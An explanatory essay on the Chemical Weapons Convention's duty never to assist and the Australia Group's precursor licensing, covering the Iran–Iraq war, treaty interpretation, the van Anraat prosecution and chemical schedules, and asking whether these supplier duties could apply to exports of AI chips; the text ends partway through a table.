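# The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty never to assist and the Australia Group's precursor controls as models for AI chips

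## The chemical treaty, the supplier group and the question about AI chips

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an international treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its members, called States Parties, may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use these weapons, and must destroy any they own. The Australia Group is an informal association of governments that coordinate their export controls on the chemicals and equipment a weapons programme would need to buy. It also covers biological weapons, which matter less here. Both instruments have to deal with the fact that much of what goes into chemical weapons is ordinary industrial goods, which companies usually intend to sell to other customers.

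Some writers on AI policy see a similar problem in the trade in chips used to train the most capable AI systems. They propose that the states that supply these chips should accept duties like those chemical suppliers already have. Whether that is sensible depends a good deal on how the chemical duties work and why governments accepted them.

### The war behind the controls

In November 1983 Iran complained to the United Nations that Iraq, with which it had been at war since 1980, was using chemical weapons. The Secretary-General sent four specialists, from Sweden, Spain, Australia and Switzerland, who spent six days in Iran in March 1984. They inspected two sites in the war zone, examined bombs and several dozen patients, and took liquid samples to laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland. The laboratories identified mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, and tabun, a nerve agent.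 In the United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984), the specialists concluded unanimously that aircraft bombs had carried both.

The UN specialists of March 1984 did not report where Iraq had obtained its supplies, although histories of the Australia Group often credit their mission with that finding. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, writes that a UN investigation revealed purchases of chemicals, equipment and materials from several Western states. The Australia Group's *History* likewise attributes to the UN team the finding that some of the goods came through legitimate trade. The Secretary-General had asked the specialists whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran, of what type and to what extent, and in their conclusions they named neither a user nor a supplier. They recorded Spanish-language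 markings on the bomb fuses but drew no inference from them. Two months later, *Chemical Warfare in the Iraq–Iran War* (1984), a fact sheet from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, still treated it as uncertain whether Iraq's supplies were made at home or came from abroad.

The evidence about suppliers therefore probably reached governments by some other route. The Australia Group's *Background Paper*, written when the Group had 30 member countries, lists it separately from the UN finding. It says that governments had proof that Iraq had used the weapons, and also "very clear evidence" that Iraq had obtained much of its material from the international chemical industry. The evidence about suppliers was embarrassing because it meant that firms in countries that condemned the attacks had helped make them possible, some perhaps knowingly and others unknowingly.

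Several governments responded in April 1984 by requiring a licence to export certain chemicals, but their rules differed. Buyers soon tried to exploit the differences, according to *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), an anniversary booklet by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls. A buyer who met an obstacle in one country could look for another with a shorter list. In April 1985 Australia proposed a meeting to harmonise the controls, and fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels that June. The Group dates its founding to that meeting, though the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) dates it to 1984.

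Membership has grown slowly since. The Australian Foreign Minister's *40th anniversary of the Australia Group* (2025) gives the membership as 42 countries and the European Union. India was the last to join, in January 2018, according to *Australia Group (AG)* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. Neither China, a very large producer of chemicals, nor Russia is a member, although Brockmann notes that Russia takes part in the other three multilateral export control groups, which deal with nuclear goods, missiles and conventional arms.

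### A ban and a licensing arrangement

The Convention came after the Group. Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva, states began to sign it in Paris in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997, almost twelve years after the Brussels meeting. During those years the main treaty was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of poison gas in war but leaves states free to make and keep it. Iraq therefore broke the Protocol by dropping the bombs, but not by buying the ingredients. The first controls on suppliers preceded any general ban on making chemical weapons, and for a decade they rested almost entirely on the governments' own policy. AI is now in a comparable position, since export controls on chips are in force but no treaty forbids any class of AI training.

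Almost every state now belongs to the Convention. The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) counted 193 States Parties in August 2025. Israel had signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither. There were still 193 parties when they met in The Hague in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

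The States Parties set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to verify that they keep their promises. Its powers are considerable by the standards of arms control. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that it can send inspectors to any member state, on routine visits or after an allegation, and that it oversees the destruction of old stockpiles and the factories that made them. All the parties sit in its annual conference, which elects an executive council of 41 states. Much of the routine work takes place at civilian chemical plants. In its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed an agreed budget for 241 industry inspections in 2027.

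The Convention binds states, but companies own most chemicals. It therefore requires each State Party to pass laws that prohibit people under its jurisdiction from doing what the treaty prohibits, as NTI explains. A chemist who makes nerve agent in a private laboratory breaks national law, and a country that has no such law breaches the Convention.

The Australia Group has none of this machinery. Its members take on no legal obligations towards one another, and they decide by consensus at a yearly meeting, usually in Paris. Australia is the permanent chair, and its foreign ministry provides a small secretariat, but there are no inspectors. The members share a set of lists and guidelines, which each of them puts into its own law. A listed chemical can still be lawfully exported, but the exporter has to apply for a licence, which the government refuses only where it sees a particular danger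 that the goods will end up in a weapons programme. The guidelines leave that decision to the "sole and sovereign judgment" of the government concerned.

The difference is clearest when something goes wrong. If a State Party makes chemical weapons, it violates international law, and the other parties can act against it through the OPCW, as they did when they suspended some of Syria's rights under the Convention. If a member of the Australia Group licenses a sale that it should have refused, it disappoints its partners and perhaps damages their trust, but it breaks no legal promise to them.

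It may, however, have broken one under the Convention. Article I(1)(d), the never-assist clause, commits each State Party never to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. The Group has long presented its licensing as a practical way to carry out that commitment, and the Romanian agency's booklet cites the clause by number. All 42 member countries are also States Parties. Some 150 other States Parties are outside the Group, and a few of them complain about how its members treat their chemical trade, but all of them have made the same commitment.

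### Precursors and the duty of a supplier

Thiodiglycol is a syrupy, colourless liquid that textile printers use as a solvent for dyes and manufacturers put into inks. It is also a precursor of mustard gas, meaning a chemical used in making the gas. Export-control specialists call such a product dual-use because it has both lawful civilian uses and harmful or prohibited ones. A drum bound for a printing works holds the same liquid as one bound for a weapons plant, so the only differences are who buys it, how much they buy and what they do with it after delivery.

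Suppose a Belgian firm receives an order from a textile company abroad for thiodiglycol, a printing solvent that can also be used to make mustard gas. Belgium belongs to both the Convention and the Australia Group, so two kinds of rule apply. Under the Convention, Belgium must not help anyone make mustard gas, and it must ensure that people and firms within its jurisdiction do not make any. Selling solvent to a textile printer is compatible with both duties. Under the Group's guidelines, Belgian officials must review the order before export. They check whether the buyer really prints textiles, whether the quantity suits a works of that size, whether another government has already turned the buyer down, and whether the goods might be sent on to a third country. If the answers worry them enough, they refuse the licence, even without proof that anyone has made a weapon or ever will.

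A supplier duty, in the sense that matters for AI, is an obligation a state has because it, or firms under its jurisdiction, supply an input to someone else's activity. Both of Belgium's obligations are supplier duties. The never-assist clause forbids contributing to a certain result but gives little guidance on how a government should avoid doing so, and a state with only the clause might have no customs officer checking drums. The guidelines describe a procedure for handling doubtful sales but leave the result it is meant to prevent to be defined elsewhere.

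Supplier duties are attractive as a way to restrain a determined government. Outsiders had little leverage over the Iraqi officials who ordered the weapons, but they had a good deal over European and American companies, which kept accounts, employed lawyers and needed their own governments' permission to export. But these duties bind only the suppliers who accept them, and a patient buyer may find another source or learn to make the input at home.

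### Compute and the chips that provide it

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. An AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers. In a training run, a developer passes text, images or other data through the model, and software adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the model's output. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, mainly multiplication and addition. Engineers call one such operation a FLOP (floating-point operation) and measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP.

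Ordinary computer processors do this work too slowly. An AI chip is a processor built to carry out very many of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) operations a second at the precision common in training, though a large training run might get only 40 per cent of that. At that lower rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the scale of the largest models of 2023, would take 10,000 H100s a month and a single H100 nearly 800 years. Developers therefore buy or rent chips by the thousand and link them in data centres. They also need chips after training, because a finished model does arithmetic to produce every answer.

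These chips are dual-use in the same sense as thiodiglycol. A cluster of them can forecast the weather or search for new drugs, but it can also train a model that some government regards as dangerous. Quantity matters too, perhaps more than it does with chemicals, since a single H100 in a university laboratory would take longer than a human lifetime to train a frontier model.

Advanced AI chips and the tools to make them come from a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those. The Dutch firm ASML builds the only lithography machines that print the finest circuits in volume, and a few companies in the United States and Japan supply most of the other critical tools.

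That concentration explains much of the interest in the chemical precedent. If a handful of states control an input that every large AI developer needs, duties on those states could in principle affect developers everywhere, including in countries that would never agree to restrict themselves. Whether duties designed for suppliers of precursors can be applied to suppliers of compute is partly a legal question and partly a practical one. The legal difficulty is that a state can only promise never to assist in a defined activity, and nobody has yet agreed what that activity would be for AI. The practical question is whether officials can make the licensing decisions, since those who can judge whether a printing works needs forty drums of solvent may or may not be able to judge what a data centre will do with forty thousand chips.

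Research on AI agreements has so far focused more on treaty bodies and inspections than on this pairing of a treaty with a supplier group. Wasil and colleagues drew lessons for AI from five arrangements, including the OPCW and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a supplier group for conventional arms and dual-use technology, but not the Australia Group. Their first lesson was that agreements need strong verification. They contrasted the OPCW with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under that convention until defectors exposed it. The Australia Group has no inspectors either, and its members rely on what licensing officers can learn before a shipment leaves and on what other governments tell them.

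A separate debate about AI and chemical weapons concerns the use of AI to design or produce toxic chemicals. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, names AI among the technologies that could change the chemical threat. An American defence official went further at a conference in London that autumn, saying that "super intelligent systems", automated chemistry and other new technologies were rapidly lowering the barriers to such weapons, according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. She was giving an opinion and cited no study. In that debate, AI is a tool that might help someone make a chemical weapon, which the Convention already forbids. The debate about supplier duties uses chemical controls only as a model. The exported goods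 are chips, and the danger, if there is one, lies in the AI system that the buyer trains on them.

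## What states promise when they undertake never to assist

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention opens with four promises. The first three ban having or transferring chemical weapons, using them, and making military preparations to use them. The fourth, Article I(1)(d), is the never-assist clause. In the text FAS reproduces, a State Party may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone to engage in any activity" that the Convention prohibits to a State Party.

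At a 1925 conference on the arms trade in Geneva, the United States proposed restraining suppliers alone, through a ban on exporting chemical weapons. According to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a guide to the later negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, many states objected that this would favour countries that already had the weapons or knew how to make them, and doubted that export controls would work. The conference settled on the Geneva Protocol instead. The first objection largely doesn't apply to the never-assist clause, because a state that accepts the clause also gives up the weapons.

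### Where the clause gets its content

Article I(1)(d) does not itself list the activities that states must not assist. They are set out elsewhere in the treaty, chiefly in the three promises just before it. Article I(5) adds the use of riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. Article V of the treaty (*Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, 1993) forbids States Parties to build new chemical weapons factories, so Article I(1)(d) also forbids them to help someone else build one. In *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note to the States Parties, the OPCW's Director-General likewise took prohibited activities to mean mainly, though not only, those in Article I.

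The scope of the duty never to assist depends on what counts as a chemical weapon. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

The wording changed during the negotiations. In his 1982 draft for the body later called the Conference on Disarmament, the chairman of the working group in Geneva proposed that states should not help anyone to engage in activities "prohibited in this Convention". The Conference's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) had the present phrase, "prohibited to a State Party". The change closes a gap, because the Convention prohibits nothing to a country that has not joined it. Under the 1982 wording, a state that helped North Korea make nerve agent could have argued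 that North Korea, which has not joined, was doing nothing the treaty prohibited. Under the present wording, the test is whether a State Party would be allowed to do the same thing.

The ban on assistance also covers helping someone else to assist, because assisting a chemical weapons programme is itself an activity that the Convention prohibits to a State Party. A government that helps a broker it knows is supplying such a programme is therefore assisting a prohibited activity, even if it never deals with the programme.

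### Anyone, in any way, under any circumstances

"Anyone" has its ordinary meaning, so it covers terrorist groups and a state's own citizens. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, which explains the treaty provision by provision, lists other states, companies and individuals. *Information About the Convention*, from India's authority for the treaty, NACWC, lists individuals, groups and other states.

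The three verbs, "assist", "encourage" and "induce", overlap. A state assists a prohibited activity by making it easier, for example by sending chemicals, money, drawings or a trained engineer. Encouragement need not involve anything material, and a promise of aid or a threat to withdraw it could induce another government to start a programme. "In any way" replaced the words "directly or indirectly" in the 1982 draft, and it seems to cover every form of help. Help can count as early as the development stage, because developing a chemical weapon is itself prohibited. A state that pays for the laboratory work has assisted, even if the work fails and no weapon is produced.

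The phrase "never under any circumstances" rules out excuses that a government at war would likely offer. The U.S. government reads the Article I prohibitions as applying even when an enemy has used chemical weapons first, whether or not that enemy belongs to the Convention, and in civil wars as well as wars between states. On this reading, a State Party cannot send precursors to an ally that has suffered a gas attack and wants to reply in kind. The 1982 draft applied the phrase only to a state's own weapons, not to its promise about assistance. A state can still withdraw from the Convention under Article XVI, on 90 days' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

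### Transfer, and the other kind of assistance

Article I(1)(a) already forbids a State Party to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, directly or indirectly, such as through a middleman. A state breaks that ban by handing over a chemical weapon, whatever the recipient then does with it. A state can break the never-assist clause by providing only advice or money.

Thiodiglycol that a buyer intends for mustard gas is itself a chemical weapon under Article II, so a state that knowingly ships it probably breaks both the ban on transferring chemical weapons and the duty never to assist. Apart from chemicals, Article II covers only munitions, devices, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with them. It does not cover a corrosion-resistant reactor vessel of the kind that any chemical works might buy. If a government sends one to a nerve agent factory, it has not transferred a chemical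 weapon, and only the never-assist clause, backed by the ban on building such factories, covers the shipment.

Article X uses the word "assistance" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean help for a State Party that faces a chemical attack or the threat of one. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) lists detectors, protective clothing, decontamination equipment, antidotes and advice on all of these. States may choose which kinds they provide. Although Article X is about defence, supplying the same goods could conceivably count as prohibited assistance, since gas masks for an army that is about to use mustard gas look more like help with military preparations than protection.

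### The biological and nuclear treaties

The three verbs had already appeared in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons. The three treaties differ in who makes the promise and how much it covers.

| Provision | Who makes the promise | Whom they may not help | With what |
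|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article I | The nuclear-weapon states in the treaty | Any non-nuclear-weapon state | Making, acquiring or gaining control of nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article III | Every party | Any state, group of states or international organisation | Making or acquiring biological agents, toxins, weapons or delivery equipment that the treaty bans |
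| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article I(1)(d) | Every State Party | Anyone | Anything the Convention prohibits to a State Party, including use |

The promise in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the narrowest. It does not stop one nuclear-weapon state from helping another, so the United States can cooperate with Britain on British warheads. Article III of the treaty separately requires exporters of nuclear material and specialised equipment to supply non-nuclear-weapon states only where international safeguards apply.

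The biological treaty bans transfers to any recipient whatsoever, so a party may not hand a finished weapon to a terrorist group. But its ban on assistance names only states and organisations of states, so a party that taught the same group to grow anthrax could argue on technical grounds that Article III did not cover the lesson. The argument would be poor, and other parts of the treaty might defeat it. The chemical treaty bans assistance to "anyone", so a party to it could not make this argument.

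### From states to people and companies

Article VII extends the promise from governments to people and companies by requiring each State Party to pass national laws, including penal ones. A State Party must also not permit prohibited activity in any place under its control, which could include a military base abroad, and it must extend its penal law to its own nationals wherever they act. The OPCW's *Legal Assistance Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001) says the rule on nationals is meant to stop criminals from escaping the treaty by moving themselves or their business to another country.

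The rule about acts abroad covers only natural persons. A Dutch citizen who arranges a sale from Singapore must answer to Dutch law, but the Convention does not oblige the Netherlands to prosecute a company for what it does there. According to the U.S. government, the negotiators also could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent when a company it partly owns develops the agent in another State Party. For the duties to declare and destroy weapons, they avoided the question by tying jurisdiction and control to places.

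National laws often repeat the never-assist clause almost unchanged. The model law that the OPCW's preparatory commission circulated in 1996 begins "No person shall" and then copies Article I nearly word for word, including the assistance clause. Pakistan's ordinance, which the website Derechos reproduces, does much the same. Sweden went further than the treaty requires by giving its courts power over these crimes no matter who commits them or where.

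Many governments were slow, though. By November 1998, eighteen months after the Convention entered into force, only 40 of its 119 States Parties had told the OPCW what laws they had passed. The OPCW judged 26 of those laws comprehensive enough to be effective, and only 18 extended to nationals abroad. In the other countries, the government had promised never to assist, but it was at best unclear whether a citizen who assisted from abroad was committing a crime. These figures are old and describe a new treaty, but they suggest that a supplier duty may take years to bind the suppliers themselves.

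States cannot soften any of this when they join. Article XXII allows no reservations to the Convention's Articles, and allows reservations to its annexes only if they are compatible with the Convention's object and purpose. A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes a treaty rule for itself. When they joined the Geneva Protocol, about 40 states reserved a right to use gas in retaliation, as UNIDIR explains, so for them the Protocol was closer to a ban on first use. Without Article XXII, a government could have exempted sales to its allies from the never-assist clause, or cases where its officials had acted in good faith. A government can still declare how it understands the text, but such a declaration cannot release it from an Article it has accepted. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, for example, recommended eleven declarations and seven conditions when it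 sent the Convention to the full Senate.

### Whether a careless licence is a breach

If officials license a sale they should have doubted and the buyer makes nerve agent, it is unclear whether their state has broken the never-assist clause. The clause does not mention knowledge or intention, and lawyers can argue for at least three readings. On the strictest, any help that contributes to a weapon is a breach, even if the helper acted innocently. On a middle reading, the state is in breach if it should have known what the buyer was doing. On the narrowest, it is in breach only if it did know, or even only if it wanted the buyer to succeed.

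Before the question of what a state knew comes the question of whether granting a licence is assistance at all. The company supplies the chemical, while the government only gives permission. The phrase "in any way" is probably broad enough to include permission, and it would be odd to treat a government that knowingly approved a shipment as a bystander. But where no licence is required, the state has done nothing that resembles assisting, so any complaint would have to be that it failed to regulate.

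The wording alone supports the strict reading. The duty does not include "knowingly" or "intentionally" in the 1982 draft, the 1992 draft or the final text. The drafters did refer to intention when they defined a chemical weapon in Article II, which suggests that they could have done so here had they wished. The preamble also refers to excluding "completely" the possibility of chemical weapons use.

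This reading creates a problem for ordinary trade. Article VI gives each State Party a right to transfer toxic chemicals and their precursors for permitted purposes. If an exporting state breached Article I every time it failed to detect a customer's lie, that right would be worth little, and no amount of checking could ensure that a sale was lawful.

The verbs "assist", "encourage" and "induce" also suggest that a state breaches the duty only if it acts with some kind of knowledge. One can assist a person by accident, but it is hard to encourage or induce somebody without meaning to, and words in a short list are usually read in light of one another. The U.S. government states no mental requirement in its analysis, but it explains that the clause stops a State Party from getting round its obligations by working through others, which is normally deliberate. However, this is one party's explanation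 to its own legislature and does not bind the other 192 parties.

The negotiating history offers limited help on the question of a licensing officer's state of mind. By UNIDIR's account, the negotiators had largely agreed Article I by 1987. The arguments over scope that it describes in the preceding years concerned the use of chemical weapons and the relation to the Geneva Protocol, and the longest disputes were about inspection. Perhaps nobody thought the licensing officer's state of mind worth disputing, or perhaps some delegations saw the question and preferred to leave it alone, but the drafts don't show which.

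If only actual knowledge counts, as on the narrow reading, a government can protect itself by not asking questions. The middle reading, that a state should have known, would prevent this, but the Convention has a separate rule that covers carelessness. Article VI(2) requires each State Party to take the necessary measures to ensure that people on its territory transfer and use toxic chemicals and precursors only for permitted purposes. A government that licenses suspicious orders without examining them would struggle to show that it took such measures, whatever it knew about any one buyer. Some national laws make a similar distinction. The OPCW noted in 1998 that, in addition to the Article I offences, certain States Parties punished transfers of listed chemicals that gravely broke the treaty's transfer rules when the danger of misuse was imminent.

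The never-assist clause is most naturally read as covering help that a state gives when it knows what the recipient is doing or has deliberately avoided finding out. On this reading, negligence falls under Articles VI and VII. But a State Party could also reasonably read the clause as imposing a stricter duty.

Academic writing on suppliers to Iraq has often dealt with a different defendant. Van der Wilt (2008), in *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*, for instance, examines what a private trader had to know. Nor has enforcement supplied an answer. When the OPCW's Executive Council began the first formal process over a major breach, in 2020, the breach in question was Syria's use of chemical weapons, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes. That falls under Article I(1)(b), and the state of mind of a supplier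 did not come into it. (The general law of state responsibility also has a rule on complicity, which exists alongside the Convention.)

### Four sales

Suppose Belgium checks a foreign printing works, finds nothing wrong and licenses the Belgian firm to sell it fifty drums of thiodiglycol. Two years later the works goes out of business, and its owner sells the unused drums to a weapons programme. When the thiodiglycol left Antwerp, the buyer intended to print textiles with it, so it was not a chemical weapon and Belgium did not transfer one. Only the strictest reading of the never-assist clause would put Belgium in breach. Belgium's position would be much worse if it learned of the diversion and then licensed a second order from the same owner.

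Now suppose that another government had warned Belgium, before the first licence, that the works was buying far more solvent than its presses could use. The readings give different results for this sale. If it is enough that Belgium should have known, Belgium is in breach unless it followed up the warning and had a good answer to it. If Belgium must actually have known, much depends on the quality of the warning. A vague rumour about the region is not knowledge, but a report that names the works and the weapons plant comes close, and an official who ignores such a report probably counts as having known.

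The warning may have gone to the intelligence service, and the trade official who signed the licence may never have seen it. The Convention treats the State Party as a single body and has no rule for combining what its different offices know.

A sale to a known weapons programme is a simpler case. Belgium would breach the never-assist clause, and because the buyer intends to make mustard gas from the thiodiglycol, Belgium would also be transferring a chemical weapon under Article I(1)(a). Its only defence would be that it wanted the export earnings and was indifferent to the gas. That defence works only if a state must share the buyer's purpose to breach the clause, which would exempt nearly all suppliers, since they sell for money.

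The last case is an item on no list, such as a pump or an unlisted precursor. The lists determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors may check, but the never-assist clause does not refer to them, so Belgium may not help a weapons programme with an unlisted pump any more than with a listed chemical. Belgium is less likely to know about the pump, though, because if it needs no licence, the firm can ship it without any official seeing the order. Unless Belgium learned of the sale some other way, it would be hard to say that it had assisted anyone, although its law should still make it a crime for the firm to assist a weapons programme.

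### The trader who supplied Iraq

No court decided any of these questions in the most frequently cited case about precursor suppliers. The case concerned an individual, Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who bought thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) gives the quantities and quotes the Dutch appeal judgment at length. Between 1985 and early 1988 he delivered more than 1,100 tons in twenty shipments, about 197 tons of it in the first year. Other suppliers had stopped by the end of 1984 at the latest, so Iraq depended on him entirely for this chemical from 1985 on. His share for 1980 to 1988 was at least 38 per cent.

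Dutch prosecutors charged Frans van Anraat with complicity in genocide, or alternatively in war crimes, for the gas attacks on Kurds in northern Iraq, including the March 1988 attack on the town of Halabja. For the attacks on Iranian territory, they charged him only with complicity in war crimes. In December 2005 the district court in The Hague acquitted him of the genocide charge, convicted him on the war crimes charges and sentenced him to fifteen years. The presiding judge said even this was "not enough to cover the seriousness of the acts", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Man Sentenced in Chemical Sale to Iraq* (2005).

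Both sides appealed. In May 2007 the appeal court upheld the acquittal and the convictions, and raised the sentence to seventeen years. It reasoned that the maximum for an accessory to such a crime was normally fifteen years, but rose to twenty because van Anraat had committed the offence repeatedly.

Frans van Anraat's knowledge was central to his conviction, because Dutch law punishes as an accessory a person who deliberately provides the means for a crime. According to the NJCM's *Supreme Court of The Netherlands* (2009), which reproduces that court's press summary, the appeal court found that he had known since at least 1986 that Iraq was turning his thiodiglycol into poison gas and would use the gas in its war with Iran. The appeal judges convicted him even though they accepted that he had no sympathy with the regime's aims and acted only for profit. According to the International Crimes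 Database's summary, *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, it was enough that he was very aware the gas would be used "in the ordinary course of events".

Dutch case law also required only that his help had promoted the crime or made it easier, not that it was indispensable. The court nevertheless thought Iraq's attacks had depended decisively on his deliveries. The convictions covered mustard gas attacks in 1987 and 1988, after the date from which the court was sure of his knowledge.

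The charge of complicity in genocide failed because the district court saw insufficient evidence that van Anraat also knew of the Iraqi leaders' intention to destroy the Kurds as a group. An intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, separates genocide from other mass killing. The court found that the leaders had this intention, and it followed the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in holding that an accomplice must have known of it.

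The appeal court reached the same result by different reasoning. It observed that Dutch law might require only that the accomplice knowingly accepted a reasonable chance of the outcome. The evidence did not prove even that, so the court declined to choose between this standard and the stricter one. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn't Genocide* (2007) says the court also rejected the finding of genocide, but the International Crimes Database summary contains no such holding.

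Van Anraat then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which rules on law and does not re-examine facts, as Zwanenburg and den Dekker (2010) explain in *Prosecutor v. Frans van Anraat*. His lawyer argued that the offence was too vague, and that a court with no power to try Saddam Hussein could not try his accessory. The Supreme Court rejected the appeal in June 2009 but cut the sentence to sixteen and a half years, solely because the proceedings had taken too long. The European Court of Human Rights turned down his application a year later. It found that using chemical weapons in war was already a crime under customary international law when he made his sales, according to the International Crimes Database. His victims had to sue separately for damages, and a civil appeal court confirmed that he must compensate them, as their lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira reported in *Decision that Van Anraat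 must pay compensation to victims of chemical attacks*.

The van Anraat judgments concerned one person's guilt for war crimes. The judges could not have found that a state had breached the Convention, because van Anraat made his last delivery almost five years before states began to sign it. They relied instead on the Geneva Protocol and the Geneva Conventions of 1949. They also did not have to decide what officials in the United States and Japan knew or should have known about the shipments that left their ports. The judgments still show how a knowledge test applies to a supplier. Someone who sells for profit and knows what the goods will be used for can be convicted, but he is acquitted on any part of the charge that requires knowledge he did not have.

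Prosecutors would have had less to prove under a law of the kind that Article VII requires. In the 1980s no treaty banned making mustard gas, so they had to connect van Anraat's thiodiglycol to attacks on particular places. A law on the OPCW's model makes it a crime to help anyone produce the gas. It would apply to a Dutch citizen who worked through foreign companies, even if Iraq had never used the gas.

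## How the treaty defines a chemical weapon and lists chemicals

Every promise in Article I depends on the definition of a chemical weapon in Article II. Under the definition's central rule, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical or precursor is a weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty permits and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

Article II bans toxic chemicals by default, unless they are intended for a permitted purpose. If the drafters had instead banned them only when somebody intends to use them as weapons, an accuser would have had to prove that intention. Under Article II, an accuser can begin by asking what the chemical is for. A government with a warehouse full of nerve agent could not defend itself by saying it had not yet decided what to do with it, because a stock with no intended purpose falls outside the exception.

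Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, whatever its origin. The definition covers natural poisons from plants and shellfish, but not the harm an explosive does by blast. A precursor is any chemical reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical. These definitions are so broad that, without the exception for permitted purposes, much of what the chemical industry makes would count as a weapon.

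The permitted purposes fall into four groups. The largest is peaceful activity, which includes industry, farming, research and medicine. States may also use toxic chemicals to develop protection against them, for instance to test gas masks. Armed forces may use them in ways that do not rely on their toxicity as a weapon, as with some rocket fuels. Police may use them for law enforcement, including riot control.

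Inspectors cannot observe an owner's intention, but the condition about types and quantities lets them weigh a stock and compare it with the amount its stated purpose requires. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but it would not need several tonnes. Read literally, the condition applies whatever the owner intends, so a firm that bought far too much of a precursor with no harmful intent would own a chemical weapon. It seems more sensible to treat the excess as evidence of intent, but the text does not settle the point. It is less clear whether inspectors could infer as much about a buyer's plans from a quantity of chips.

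### Chlorine, a weapon on no list

Chlorine is on none of the Convention's three lists. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with it, and manufacturers need it for PVC and many other products. The German army released it from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, and attackers used it repeatedly in the Syrian civil war. Under the Convention, a cylinder of chlorine bound for a waterworks becomes a chemical weapon if a soldier takes it to gas a village.

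In the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), a decision about law enforcement, the States Parties confirmed that the prohibitions "are not limited to chemicals specifically listed". The definition of a chemical weapons factory also extends to unlisted chemicals. It covers plants for the final stage of making the most tightly controlled chemicals, and plants for any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. A newly invented nerve agent would probably meet that test.

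### How a chemical gets onto a schedule

The three lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals for governments and inspectors to watch routinely. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Listing a chemical triggers declarations, inspections and trade rules, but whether anybody has a chemical weapon depends on the general purpose criterion.

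The annex sets criteria for each schedule based on how dangerous a chemical is and how useful it is to industry. For Schedule 1, the States Parties consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon, whether it poses a high risk for some other reason, and whether it has little or no permitted use. A chemical might pose a high risk, for example, because it is extremely toxic, is structurally similar to a chemical already in the schedule, or is the last precursor before a Schedule 1 poison.

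Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk, because of their toxicity or their importance as precursors, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, could be used as weapons, or are important in making them, but that industry may produce in large commercial quantities.

The order of the schedules therefore depends on more than how poisonous the chemicals are. Phosgene, a choking gas that armies used in the First World War, is in Schedule 3, which has the lightest rules. In *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the treaty's trade rules, OPCW officials Rautenbach and Kumar say that phosgene's civilian use is in plastics, and they link the lighter rules to the large volumes of such chemicals that industry makes.

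Chlorine also seems to meet the criteria for Schedule 3. But the States Parties only have to take the criteria into account, so they were free to leave chlorine out. They may have thought that declarations about such a common chemical would create a lot of paperwork and give inspectors little useful information.

A single entry can cover a whole family of related chemicals, so the schedules cover many more chemicals than they have entries. According to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's reference list contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that States Parties had declared by the end of 2023.

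The table sets out the main rules. Part A of each schedule lists toxic chemicals, and part B lists precursors.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical civilian use | Little or none, apart from small amounts in research and medicine | Textile dyeing, flame retardants | Plastics, cosmetics, cement |
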